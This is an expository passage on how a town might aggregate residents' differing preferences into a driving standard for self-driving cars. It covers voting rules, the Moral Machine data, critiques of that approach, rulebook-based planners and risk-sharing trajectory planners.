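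To choose a standard, the town needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns people's differing preferences into one decision. Social choice theory is the study of these rules. There are many of them, and they can produce different decisions from the same preferences.

### When majorities contradict each other

Majority voting is the obvious rule, but it can fail with as few as three options. Take the car behind a cyclist, which can pass closely within its lane, cross the solid centre line to pass widely, or wait. Suppose the town consists of three groups of equal size:

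| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Pass closely | Pass widely | Wait |
| Cyclists | Pass widely | Wait | Pass closely |
| People who put the law first | Wait | Pass closely | Pass widely |

Commuters and the law-first group prefer a close pass to a wide one. Commuters and cyclists prefer a wide pass to waiting, while cyclists and the law-first group prefer waiting to a close pass. Whatever the car does, there is another option that two-thirds of the town would prefer.

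If the council votes on two manoeuvres at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. If it first compares a close pass with a wide one, the close pass wins and then loses to waiting. If it first compares the wide pass with waiting, the wide pass wins and then loses to the close one. Whoever sets that order can therefore choose how cars treat cyclists.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He set four conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences may always prevail. With three or more options,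 no rule meets all four conditions.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule of this kind can avoid every problem for every possible set of rankings. It does not imply that cycles are common, that all rules are equally bad, or that a town can't choose a standard. A town can give up one of the conditions, limit the questions it votes on, or use information about how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out.

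The Borda count gives up the condition about pairs. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. In the example every manoeuvre gets the same number of points, so the council would still need a way to break the tie. Options the Borda count would never select can also affect the result, which is a worse problem for a planner. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues give an example in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Half the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w*, and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. The Borda count selects *x*, but if *u* and *v* drop out, it selects *y*. A planner's list of possible paths changes several times a second, so a car that used the Borda count to choose among them might switch between two paths because a third had appeared or disappeared.

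Limiting the question works well when the options lie on a single scale and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose five residents want cars to leave cyclists 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 metres of space. The median, 1.3 metres, beats every other distance in a majority vote, because at least three people prefer it to any narrower distance and at least three prefer it to any wider one. Residents also can't gain by exaggerating. If the resident who wants 1.5 metres asks for 2.1, the median stays at 1.3. If the town used the average, her request would raise it from 1.38 to the 1.5 metres she wants.

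### Averaging the weights

Most manoeuvres differ in several respects at once, so they don't lie on one scale. An alternative is to average the weights that people give to each feature. The options from the choice experiment show what can happen. Under option A, the car strays into a bus lane and seriously injures a pedestrian, and under option B, it swerves onto the wrong side of the road and the pedestrian has a minor injury. Everyone gives each level of harm a weight of −1.2, but 60% of the population weigh law-breaking at −0.5 and 40% at −0.8. The averaged weight on law-breaking is −0.62:

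| | Score of A | Score of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the population | −2.90 | −2.70 | B |
| 40% of the population | −3.20 | −3.60 | A |
| Averaged weights | −3.02 | −3.06 | A |

A car using the averaged weights would choose A, although the majority prefers B. One defence of this result is that the minority cares more. A is better than B by 0.4 for the minority, while B is better than A by only 0.2 for the majority. Multiplying each difference by the size of the group gives 0.16 in favour of A and 0.12 in favour of B.

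This defence works only if a point means the same for both groups. It may not, because estimated weights shrink when people answer less consistently. If some of the 40% were tired or confused when they took the survey, researchers might estimate the group's weights as −0.6 for harm and −0.4 for law-breaking. The ratio between the two is unchanged, but the averages across both groups become −0.96 and −0.46. B then wins with −2.34 against −2.38, and the minority loses because some of its members answered less consistently.

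Researchers could rescale everyone's answers so that one level of harm always has a weight of −1. People's weights on law-breaking could then be compared, but only by assuming that harm matters equally to everyone. Researchers could instead give each person the same total weight to spread over all the features. This treats people equally but hides that some care more than others about how cars behave. No survey of choices can determine which method is right, because choices show only how each person trades one feature against another.

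Averaging is also unsuitable for conventions. Where a lane closes after 400 metres, drivers in one district might merge as soon as they see the sign, while drivers in another stay in the lane until it ends. A car that averaged the two would merge after 200 metres. The early mergers would think it was jumping the queue, and the late mergers would not expect it to move over yet. A town with both conventions should pick one and put up a sign telling drivers which to follow.

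### A voting system for emergencies

Noothigattu and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind using 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. They describe each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of characters of each of 20 types, and the total number of characters.

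The system first estimates a set of weights for each voter, using a model similar to the logit model, and then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a summary model. In an emergency, the car would use this summary model to score the available outcomes and choose the one with the highest score. Averaging in advance matters because a car couldn't run a million separate models in a fraction of a second. The system is meant only as a last resort, when technical ways to avoid the dilemma and any legal rules have failed to settle the matter.

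Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters with their summary model. The option with the highest score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalises an option when voters rank it higher. The model also removes the instability of the Borda count. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 paper, extends the theory to other ways of defining when one option is better than another, including by majority preference, and finds that the same option wins. These results are useful, but they hold because the averaging has already removed the disagreement. The commuters, cyclists and law-first residents would become one average resident with a single ranking, so no voting cycle could arise.

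Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary model by comparing its choices in 3,000 cases with those of a Borda count over the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging the models therefore loses little compared with running a Borda count over them, but the individual models may not represent the voters accurately. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of features, so many sets of weights would fit one person's answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, the system found the right winner only 74.6% of the time, even with 30 choices per voter, though some of the errors would cancel out in a larger group.

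The test would also miss the conflict between averages and majorities. The individual models include random variation in people's answers, and in the example above this variation alone reduces B's share of answers from 60% to about 49%. The Borda count would therefore select A, as the averaged weights do, and the test would show agreement even though most people's weights favour B.

Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's designers, told The Outline that it was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment. He and his colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been poorly informed, that gender and profession are contentious grounds for deciding who lives, and that the data don't include probabilities or degrees of injury. They suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and falling back on the vote where those principles don't settle a case.

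#### How much a minority gets

Michael Feffer and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how averaging divides disputes between a majority and a minority. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), they represent each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length and assume that everyone in a group has the same weights. The more the arrows diverge, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between them but closer to the majority's, and its position determines how many disputes each group wins. These figures follow from their model:

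| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all choices | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 26% |
| 20% | 16% | 6% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and it loses most where the groups disagree most. This is a serious drawback for a social contract, because the minority has the most reason to reject the standard.

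If people also misreport their weights, the majority can do better still. In the two-option example, the 60% could claim to weigh law-breaking at −0.3. The average would then be −0.5, the majority's true weight, and B would win. The minority could respond by claiming −1.1, which would bring the average back to −0.62. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the groups eventually stop changing their claims, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, they may never stop.

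They assume that people report weights directly and know what others will report. Ordinary survey participants don't know their own weights or anyone else's, but a motorists' association could tell its members how to answer. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* adds that such a system must stop people from voting more than once.

Taking the median of each weight would limit the effect of any one person's exaggeration, but if there were two groups whose members all agreed with each other, the larger group would win every dispute even when everybody was honest. Choosing one person at random and using her preferences would give each group influence in proportion to its size, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Critics of this method, called random dictatorship, think it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody who isn't chosen. It would also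 make cars unpredictable if a different person were chosen for each car. Choosing one person for the whole town each year would avoid that, but cars might then give a cyclist 1.5 metres of room one year and 1 metre the next.

### Etienne's objection

The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the whole approach. His article *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020) warns against using the Moral Machine to decide what cars ought to do. According to Eryn Rigley's 2022 summary, which has the same title, he objects that the participants were disproportionately tech-savvy, that nobody can be sure their votes reflected what they really believed, and that they gave immediate reactions instead of reasoning about what was right. In Etienne's words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He adds that people settle ethical questions by reasoning and debating,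 and that giving such decisions to a machine breaks the chain of responsibility, because a machine is not a moral agent. In the abstract of a talk, Etienne calls computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

Noothigattu and colleagues partly answered the charge of ignorance by arguing that much of the noise cancels out when a system combines many voters. That works for random errors but not for shared ones. If most participants forget that a car can brake, collecting more answers won't remove the mistake. A related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh offers a better answer. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the subject well. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. So the method can use informed voters, although they are much harder to find for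 every road in a country.

Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Libération (2017) that the aim was to anticipate public outrage over certain accidents, not to press lawmakers to follow the measured preferences. A regulator could use surveys in this way to predict whether people will reject a standard, without letting the results determine what the standard should be.

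Etienne is right that a vote doesn't show what is morally correct. But traffic standards also settle questions on which reasonable people disagree even after careful thought, such as how long a driver should wait behind a cyclist, and reasoning may never produce a single answer to these. According to Rigley, his alternative is to leave ethical decisions to human drivers, which is impossible in a vehicle without a driver. She accepts his distinction between describing people's morals and prescribing what they should do, but finds his broader case against such vehicles less convincing, because the difficulty of expressing human ethics in code doesn't mean that machines will never be involved in ethical decisions.

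The point about responsibility is stronger, because a company could defend a harmful standard by saying that the public had voted for it. To prevent this, a named authority would have to adopt the result and take responsibility for it, as a minister does for a speed limit.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Travis LaCroix makes a related criticism of researchers who use trolley-style dilemmas to check whether a machine decides correctly. He considers this a misuse of thought experiments that philosophers designed for another purpose. If he is right, matching the public's answers to such dilemmas doesn't show that a car is ethical. His criticism applies less to surveys about ordinary manoeuvres, which measure what people will accept from the cars around them.

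### Weighing and talking

Stakeholder methods ask a smaller group to give reasons as well as preferences. Multi-criteria decision analysis, for instance, breaks a decision into criteria, scores each option on every criterion, and combines the scores using agreed weights. Dubljević, List and colleagues (2021) applied it in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* to four ways of organising traffic:

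- no self-driving cars
- self-driving cars without regulation
- regulated cars that private individuals may own
- regulated cars that only commercial fleets may own

Nineteen experts, from fields including engineering, philosophy and public policy, assessed 13 possible harms and eight possible benefits. The harms ranged from deaths and damage to property to lost jobs and the marginalisation of communities. The experts completed a first survey, discussed the criteria and options at a workshop in February 2020, and repeated their assessments after seeing the earlier results. They judged both regulated schemes less harmful than having unregulated self-driving cars or none at all, and the scheme with regulated fleets the least harmful and most beneficial.

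The researchers also rescaled each expert's weights to total 100, because one expert could give a criterion at most 1 point while another gave it 100. After rescaling, most experts had similar priorities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 19 experts co-wrote the paper and they saw the group's results between rounds. Dubljević and colleagues later went outside the panel and studied the views of professional drivers in *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*.

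The analysis compared policies instead of manoeuvres, but a town could use the same procedure to choose a passing distance. Engineers would score each distance for its risk to the cyclist and the delay to drivers, and residents would set the weights. This would keep disputes about facts separate from disputes about values. However, in a weighted sum, enough time saved by drivers can outweigh any risk to a cyclist, so the town would also need to limit that risk.

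Unlike counting votes, discussion can change people's preferences. In the voting cycle, the law-first group ranked the wide pass last because it crosses a solid line. If cyclists explained how dangerous a close pass is, the group might still prefer waiting but rank the close pass last instead. The wide pass would then beat waiting with the votes of commuters and cyclists, and beat the close pass with the votes of cyclists and the law-first group. This would end the cycle, even though the groups would still have three different first choices.

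Feffer and colleagues likewise recommend deliberation alongside voting, citing work that suggests the two together can produce better results than voting alone. They don't test this combination for self-driving cars. Deliberation can also go badly if confident speakers dominate or the people most at risk can't attend.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose combining surveys with argument in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021). They treat public preferences as one input into a process of seeking coherence between people's attitudes and competing ethical principles. Policymakers can then use some preferences and disregard others, provided they explain why. This extends reflective equilibrium, which Bergmann and colleagues recommended, from one person's convictions to a whole society's. People could still disagree about which preferences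 to disregard.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

A single person can face a similar problem when she isn't sure which moral theory is right. Suppose she is 70% confident that a car may cross a solid line whenever it is safe, and 30% confident that doing so is a serious wrong. If crossing is 1 point better than waiting under the first theory and 5 points worse under the second, its expected value relative to waiting is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the car should wait. Philosophers call this method maximising expected choice-worthiness. Under a simpler rule, "my favourite theory", she follows the theory she finds most plausible, so the car crosses. Maximising expected choice-worthiness again needs a common scale, this time between theories, and it is hard to justify counting a broken rule exactly five times as much as a small saving in time.

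Nick Bostrom's moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credibility, which avoids comparing the theories directly. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, built such a parliament from the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine participants. They defined six principles, measured how often people's choices fitted each one, and distributed 100 delegates accordingly. The delegates then voted on the dilemmas by majority, by Borda count, or by letting the largest group decide.

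The Borda count seemed to work well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on how one formulates the principles. One principle, for example, is to save as many years of life as possible. The researchers assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85. A child has 75 years left and a senior 25, so one child counts for as much as three seniors. If they had assumed seniors were 70, one child would count for as much as five.

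The choice of principles also matters. Listing several versions of a theory can give it more delegates. Three of the six principles are versions of utilitarianism, and a choice that saves more people may fit all three. The principle the researchers call "contractarian deontology" simply favours pedestrians who are crossing legally, whereas a contractarian in the usual sense would first ask whether pedestrians had reason to agree to the law.

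Treating a divided town like one uncertain person also changes the problem from disagreement to doubt. A cyclist who objects to close passing may have no doubts, and she hasn't agreed to have her objection treated as 10% of somebody else's uncertainty. A moral parliament may help a regulator who is unsure what to do, but it doesn't show that the people who lose the vote have reason to accept the result.

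### What no local majority may decide

Any of these methods could produce a standard that no majority has the right to impose. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee dealt with a similar problem in business ethics, where companies work in countries with different customs. Their integrative social contracts theory, set out most fully in *Ties That Bind* (1999), combines two levels of agreement.

The first level is a hypothetical contract among all rational people. They realise that they can't write detailed moral rules for every setting, so they leave each community a "moral free space" in which to make its own. The second level consists of these local agreements. A local norm counts as authentic if most members of the community follow and approve of it, and if members are free to speak against it or leave. To be binding, it must also be compatible with hypernorms, principles so basic that they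 apply to every community. Donaldson and Dunfee look for evidence of hypernorms in agreement among religions, philosophies, legal systems and international declarations. They add priority rules for conflicts between communities. One allows a community to apply its own norms to dealings among its members as long as this doesn't significantly harm outsiders.

A rule about how long cars wait behind cyclists would fall within the moral free space. One town might let a car pass after 10 seconds and another only after a minute, as long as both require a safe gap. Neither rule denies anyone's basic claims, and a visitor loses at most a little time.

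Suppose instead that a town votes to let cars impose twice as much risk on people over 75 as on anyone else. If the vote is honest and most residents approve of the rule, it could be an authentic local norm. It would still not be binding, because it treats some residents' lives as worth less than others'. Under this theory, the developer must refuse to apply the rule even if a survey shows that the town wants it.

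#### The argument from human rights

Human-rights law sets a more definite limit than hypernorms do. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the law must protect everyone's right to life. The Convention allows only a few exceptions, such as force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. Programming a car to sacrifice one category of people in an emergency isn't among them. Article 14 forbids discrimination in applying the Convention's rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights entitles everyone to equal protection of the law.

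Critics of the Moral Machine have used these provisions to argue that its findings must not guide cars. They say that if cars always hit the older person in one country and the child in another, the law would fail to protect older people in the first and children in the second, whatever the majority preferred. They also think each person would have a 50% chance of surviving an ordinary accident, and that programming cars this way would reduce that chance to zero for everyone in the disfavoured category.

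The comparison is too simple, since a pedestrian and a passenger rarely have equal chances in an ordinary crash, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. A state that approved such a program would be deciding in advance whose life to protect less, however large the majority in favour. The German ethics code's ban on using personal features to choose between people rests on a similar idea.

The argument is much less informative about everyday driving. Any speed limit above zero exposes people to some risk of death, yet no one concludes that speed limits violate the right to life. Equal protection also doesn't require identical treatment. A slow pedestrian needs more time to cross, so a car that waits longer for her gives her the same protection as everyone else. The car can decide how long to wait based on her walking speed, without estimating her age.

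#### Disputed hypernorms

The main objection to Donaldson and Dunfee's theory is that people also disagree about the hypernorms. If widespread agreement is the evidence for a hypernorm, favouring the young looks like a good candidate, because participants in all 130 countries with enough answers in the Moral Machine showed that preference. Yet it would be wrong under the human-rights argument. Donaldson and Dunfee could reply that considered documents such as treaties are better evidence than quick answers on a website. That is plausible, but they would have to judge which kinds of agreement count, and diplomats who drafted a treaty may share prejudices just as website visitors do.

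People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone accepts that lives have equal value. Some would infer that a car should save the larger group, and others that it should give each person an equal chance of survival. Either side could call its reading a hypernorm and use it to overrule a town that had chosen the other.

A regulator can limit this problem by keeping the list of universal rules short. Treaties, constitutions and most moral theories support a ban on giving people less protection because of their race, sex, age or wealth. A universal rule on whether the number of people at risk should matter has far less support. For contested principles like this one, letting countries decide openly is safer than presenting one side's view as beyond dispute.

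### People outside the agreement

Visitors are a hard case for a local contract because they are subject to a standard they didn't help choose. A tourist hasn't agreed to a town's rules merely by being there. Donaldson and Dunfee rely on people's freedom to leave a community, but a tourist halfway across a road can't use that freedom, and she may not know the rule until a car fails to stop.

It is reasonable to expect visitors to accept local arrangements that are easy to see or learn, such as a sign for merging. For anything that affects their safety, the car's design should allow for people who don't know the custom. For example, where a flash of the headlights means "go ahead", a foreign driver may read it as a warning, so a car giving way should slow down visibly instead of relying on the flash. This delays residents slightly but protects visitors, who had no vote on the local standard.

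Residents can also be left out of the agreement in practice. Suppose 5% of the people in a town use wheelchairs and need cars to wait a few seconds longer at crossings. They would lose a majority vote on waiting times every year, since the same people would always be in the minority. The median preferred wait would not reflect their needs, and the average would be longer by only a fraction of a second. Bargaining would help them only if they had a good alternative to an agreement, which people who can't drive or walk often lack.

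A town could deal with this by limiting the risk to each person before it counts any preferences. Residents could then vote only on waiting times that let everyone cross safely. The limit would also cover children and visitors, who don't vote. A minority would still have less influence over matters of convenience, but the majority couldn't raise anyone's risk above the limit for its own convenience.

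#### Should owners choose their own setting?

Letting each owner choose a setting seems to avoid the need for agreement. It might also lead more people to buy a self-driving car. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* points out that people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike, so even a perfect moral program would do no good if nobody bought the car.

But the owner would then choose how much risk to impose on people who had no part in the purchase. Reed and colleagues rejected an "ethical knob" for this reason. Owners who expected other cars to push in would also have a reason to choose a pushy setting themselves, so the local standard would gradually become whatever the most assertive owners had selected.

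Owners can reasonably choose how a car treats them, such as how firmly it brakes in normal traffic or whether it takes a slower, smoother route. They could also be allowed to give cyclists more room than the standard requires. This generosity needs a limit, since a car that waits far longer than others expect may hold up an ambulance or provoke the driver behind into overtaking dangerously. An adult who accepts more risk for herself can't accept it for a child in the back seat. A robotaxi's owner is a company, which would choose the setting without bearing any of the physical risk.

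## Building the local standard into the vehicle

Once a town has agreed on a standard, engineers can write each part of it into the planner as a fixed constraint, a ranked rule or a weighted penalty, and the choice affects how the car drives.

### Constraints, rankings and weights

Suppose a town wants cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room, stay on their own side of a solid line and avoid long delays. A self-driving car behind a cyclist can pass with 0.9 metres of room, cross the line to leave more room, or wait.

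If the distance and the line are fixed constraints, the planner discards both passes and the car waits as long as the cyclist is ahead. Constraints are easy to check, but they don't help the planner choose when every path breaks one. *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior* (Dietrich and Weisswange, 2019) raises this problem with an approach by Gerdes and Thornton that assigns an infinite cost to breaching a moral duty. If every option endangers a life, every cost is infinite and the planner can't rank the options.

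With ranked rules, the planner compares paths on the most important rule and uses the next one only to break ties. It can always choose a path, because it ranks a gap of 1.4 metres above one of 0.9. But if delay ranks last, the car still waits indefinitely, since no delay can outweigh crossing the line. It would also prefer a gap of 1.41 metres to one of 1.40, even if the extra centimetre added a minute to the trip.

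Weighted penalties allow trade-offs. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point, crossing the line adds 8, and every 10 cm short of the required passing distance adds 5. The wide pass then scores 8 points and a close pass that is 60 cm short scores 30, so the car crosses the line if it would otherwise wait more than 8 seconds. But if oncoming traffic blocks the wide pass, the car passes too close to the cyclist once it expects to wait more than 30 seconds. A town that would never accept this should make the passing distance a constraint or rank it above delay.

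*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats strict rankings and weighted costs as special cases of a more general structure, the rulebook. Giving each rule its own rank corresponds to a strict ranking, and putting every rule at the same rank corresponds to weighted costs.

### A base rulebook and two towns

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess, because a score of 1 for any violation of a 45 km/h limit would treat one second at 46 km/h like a minute at 90. For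 a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

A rulebook ranks some rules above others but may leave some pairs unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

In one of their examples, an obstacle, say a parked van, partly blocks the lane. The car has four possible paths:

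| Path | Blocked by the van | Leaves the lane | Too close to the van | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| Cross the line in a wider curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The base rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them and unranked against each other. Staying behind the van is the worst path because it alone violates the top rule. The wider curve is worse than the ordinary crossing because it is longer. Neither squeezing past nor crossing the line is better, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps and no higher rule separates them.

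One town might rank lane keeping above clearance, and another might do the reverse. Censi and his co-authors tried both orders in the planner for a test car, a Renault Zoe. To get around a stationary vehicle, the planner chose a path that stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and one that crossed the line when clearance did.

If a town leaves the two rules unranked, the planner can still reach a decision because the developers add priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues think developers can acceptably settle details this way, but not safety and liability, for which they want national or global rules set after an informed public debate.

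#### What a region may change

A region can adapt a base rulebook in three ways. It can rank two unranked rules, as the towns did. It can merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance as a weighted sum. It can also add a rule below all the existing ones. After any of these changes, a path that was strictly better than another under the base rulebook is provably still strictly better.

This guarantee is useful for a social contract because no town could use these changes to reverse a shared priority. But it limits what the base can contain. Censi and his co-authors suggest that an international rulebook could let regional rulebooks specify which side of the road to drive on. If the international rulebook included passenger comfort, a region could add "drive on the left" only below comfort, which would be absurd. The base should therefore contain only the rules that no local rule may override,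 much like Donaldson and Dunfee's hypernorms, and leave comfort and progress to the regions.

Setting the priorities would also be a lot of work. In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and his co-authors estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, far too many to compare in a public consultation. Sorting the rules into a dozen priority groups, as they propose, leaves 66 pairs to compare.

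The choice between these rankings can change which vehicle the car hits. In another test, the researchers fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 m/s, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the other vehicle slightly harder. The second ranking puts avoiding liability above reducing harm, which people might not notice if they saw only the names of the rules.

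#### How much risk counts as a violation

A rulebook scores outcomes, but a planner has to choose while other people's actions are still uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a tolerance, and counts only risk above the tolerance as a violation.

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The severity of a collision is the square of the impact speed, and the probabilities are invented:

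| Path | Chance of hitting someone | Severity if it happens | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Brake gently | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0 | – | 0 |

Gentle braking makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians would take it as a sign that the car is giving way. In a town where nobody read it that way, gentle braking would have an average severity of 0.175, lower than keeping the same speed.

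Avoiding collisions ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. If the town tolerates an average severity of 0.3, the car keeps going. If it tolerates none, the car stops, or moves over if the town tolerates leaving the lane by a metre. If the town instead looks at the worst case and tolerates a severity of 200, the car brakes gently. The ranking is the same in all of these cases, so agreeing on the ranking alone would not determine how the car behaves.

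### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines a limit on risk with weighted costs. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to each person. It sets aside paths above a maximum acceptable risk, picks the lowest-cost path from the rest, and repeats this at the next time step.

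Risk is again probability times harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury:

*H* = 1 / [1 + exp(*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub>)]

Δ*v* is the person's change in velocity, and *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on where the impact occurs. The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. Each party's change in velocity is the speed at which they meet multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 12 m/s hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 6.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s.

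The cost of a path's risks has four parts:

cost = *w*<sub>B</sub> × (average risk − responsibility discount) + *w*<sub>E</sub> × average difference in risk + *w*<sub>M</sub> × (worst harm)<sup>*γ*</sup>

The average difference compares every pair of people, so it is high when one person bears most of the danger. The worst-harm term is a version of maximin that ignores probability. The discount gives less weight to risks borne by people who are responsible for them, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. It also gives slightly less weight to risks borne by drivers, because they bring a heavy vehicle onto the road.

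The report's first example shows how the average and the difference can conflict. The risks below are to the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the self-driving car's passenger:

| Path | Risks | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 6, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Wide pass | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Wait | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Suppose the penalty for delay rules out waiting and the worst-harm term is ignored. The car passes the cyclist closely if only average risk counts, but widely once the difference in risk has more than a sixth of the two terms' combined weight. If the town discounts the cyclist's risk by half because she has no lights, that share must exceed 29%. A Dutch town, where courts expect drivers to allow for unlit cyclists, might set a much smaller discount than a town that blames the cyclists.

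A small error in the discount formula could have an ethical effect. Geisslinger and colleagues want the car never to gain by endangering a responsible person, but in their paper the total risk is divided by the number of people and the discount is not. In this example, the undivided discount for the close pass would be 3 and the average risk 2, so the car would score the path as better the more danger it put the cyclist in. Dividing the discount by the number of people, as in the figures above, removes the problem.

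The exponent *γ* matters just as much. It shrinks the worst-harm term, which ignores probability, to keep it from outweighing the others. If the risks in the table are in millionths and the worst harm is 0.5, an exponent of 20 reduces the term to about one millionth. But if the worst harm is 0.8, as it might be in a head-on collision, the term is still more than 0.01 and would outweigh the others unless its weight were tiny. If a town agreed on equal weights, its cars might therefore never cross the line.

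#### The cap and what it leaves out

The maximum acceptable risk caps the risk that a path may impose on any one person. If the cap in the example is 2.5 units, both passes exceed it and the car waits. If it is 4, the wide pass is allowed. When every path exceeds the cap, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost.

A locality could set the cap, the weights, the exponent and the discounts, and decide how heavily to weigh progress and comfort against risk. The injury model and the predictions should come from local evidence, not a vote. Geisslinger and his co-authors want all road users to reach a consensus on the ethical settings. They also mention letting individuals choose, which could bring back the "ethical knob" that Reed and colleagues rejected.

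Surveys don't yet provide these numbers. Gros and colleagues estimated weights for features such as the victim's age and the legality of the car's action, but the planner has no matching term for age and uses legality only to assign responsibility. Krügel and Uhl's experiment comes closer to providing them because participants moved risk from one group to another. Researchers could adapt it to estimate how much extra total risk people would accept for a more equal distribution.

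The planner also distributes only risk. Its terms for progress and comfort cover only the self-driving car's own journey, so the formula leaves out a driver stuck behind it. Dietrich and Weisswange argue that a car should also fairly distribute the opportunity to make progress and drive comfortably among everyone on the road.

#### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and his co-authors ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others built to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that didn't consider risk. They set the ethical weights equal but left out responsibility, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and couldn't react.

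Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that the planner was minimising.

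The ethical planner's advantage was less clear in the simulated crashes, which are a better test. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulations therefore show that the ethical planner can shift estimated risk, but they are weak evidence that it would injure fewer pedestrians than a selfish one.

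A later comparison in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* also supports this. A car that balanced everyone's risks reduced overall traffic risk the most, though with slightly more risk to itself.

### Numbers nobody has agreed on

*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) sets out a five-step procedure for dangerous situations, based on existing laws, standards and research. The car estimates the risk of each path to each person, then checks whether it can fulfil its basic safety duties. If it can't, it ignores comfort and progress. Next, it excludes prohibited paths, adjusts the remaining risks for each person's vulnerability, and chooses the path with the lowest weighted sum of total risk and inequality.

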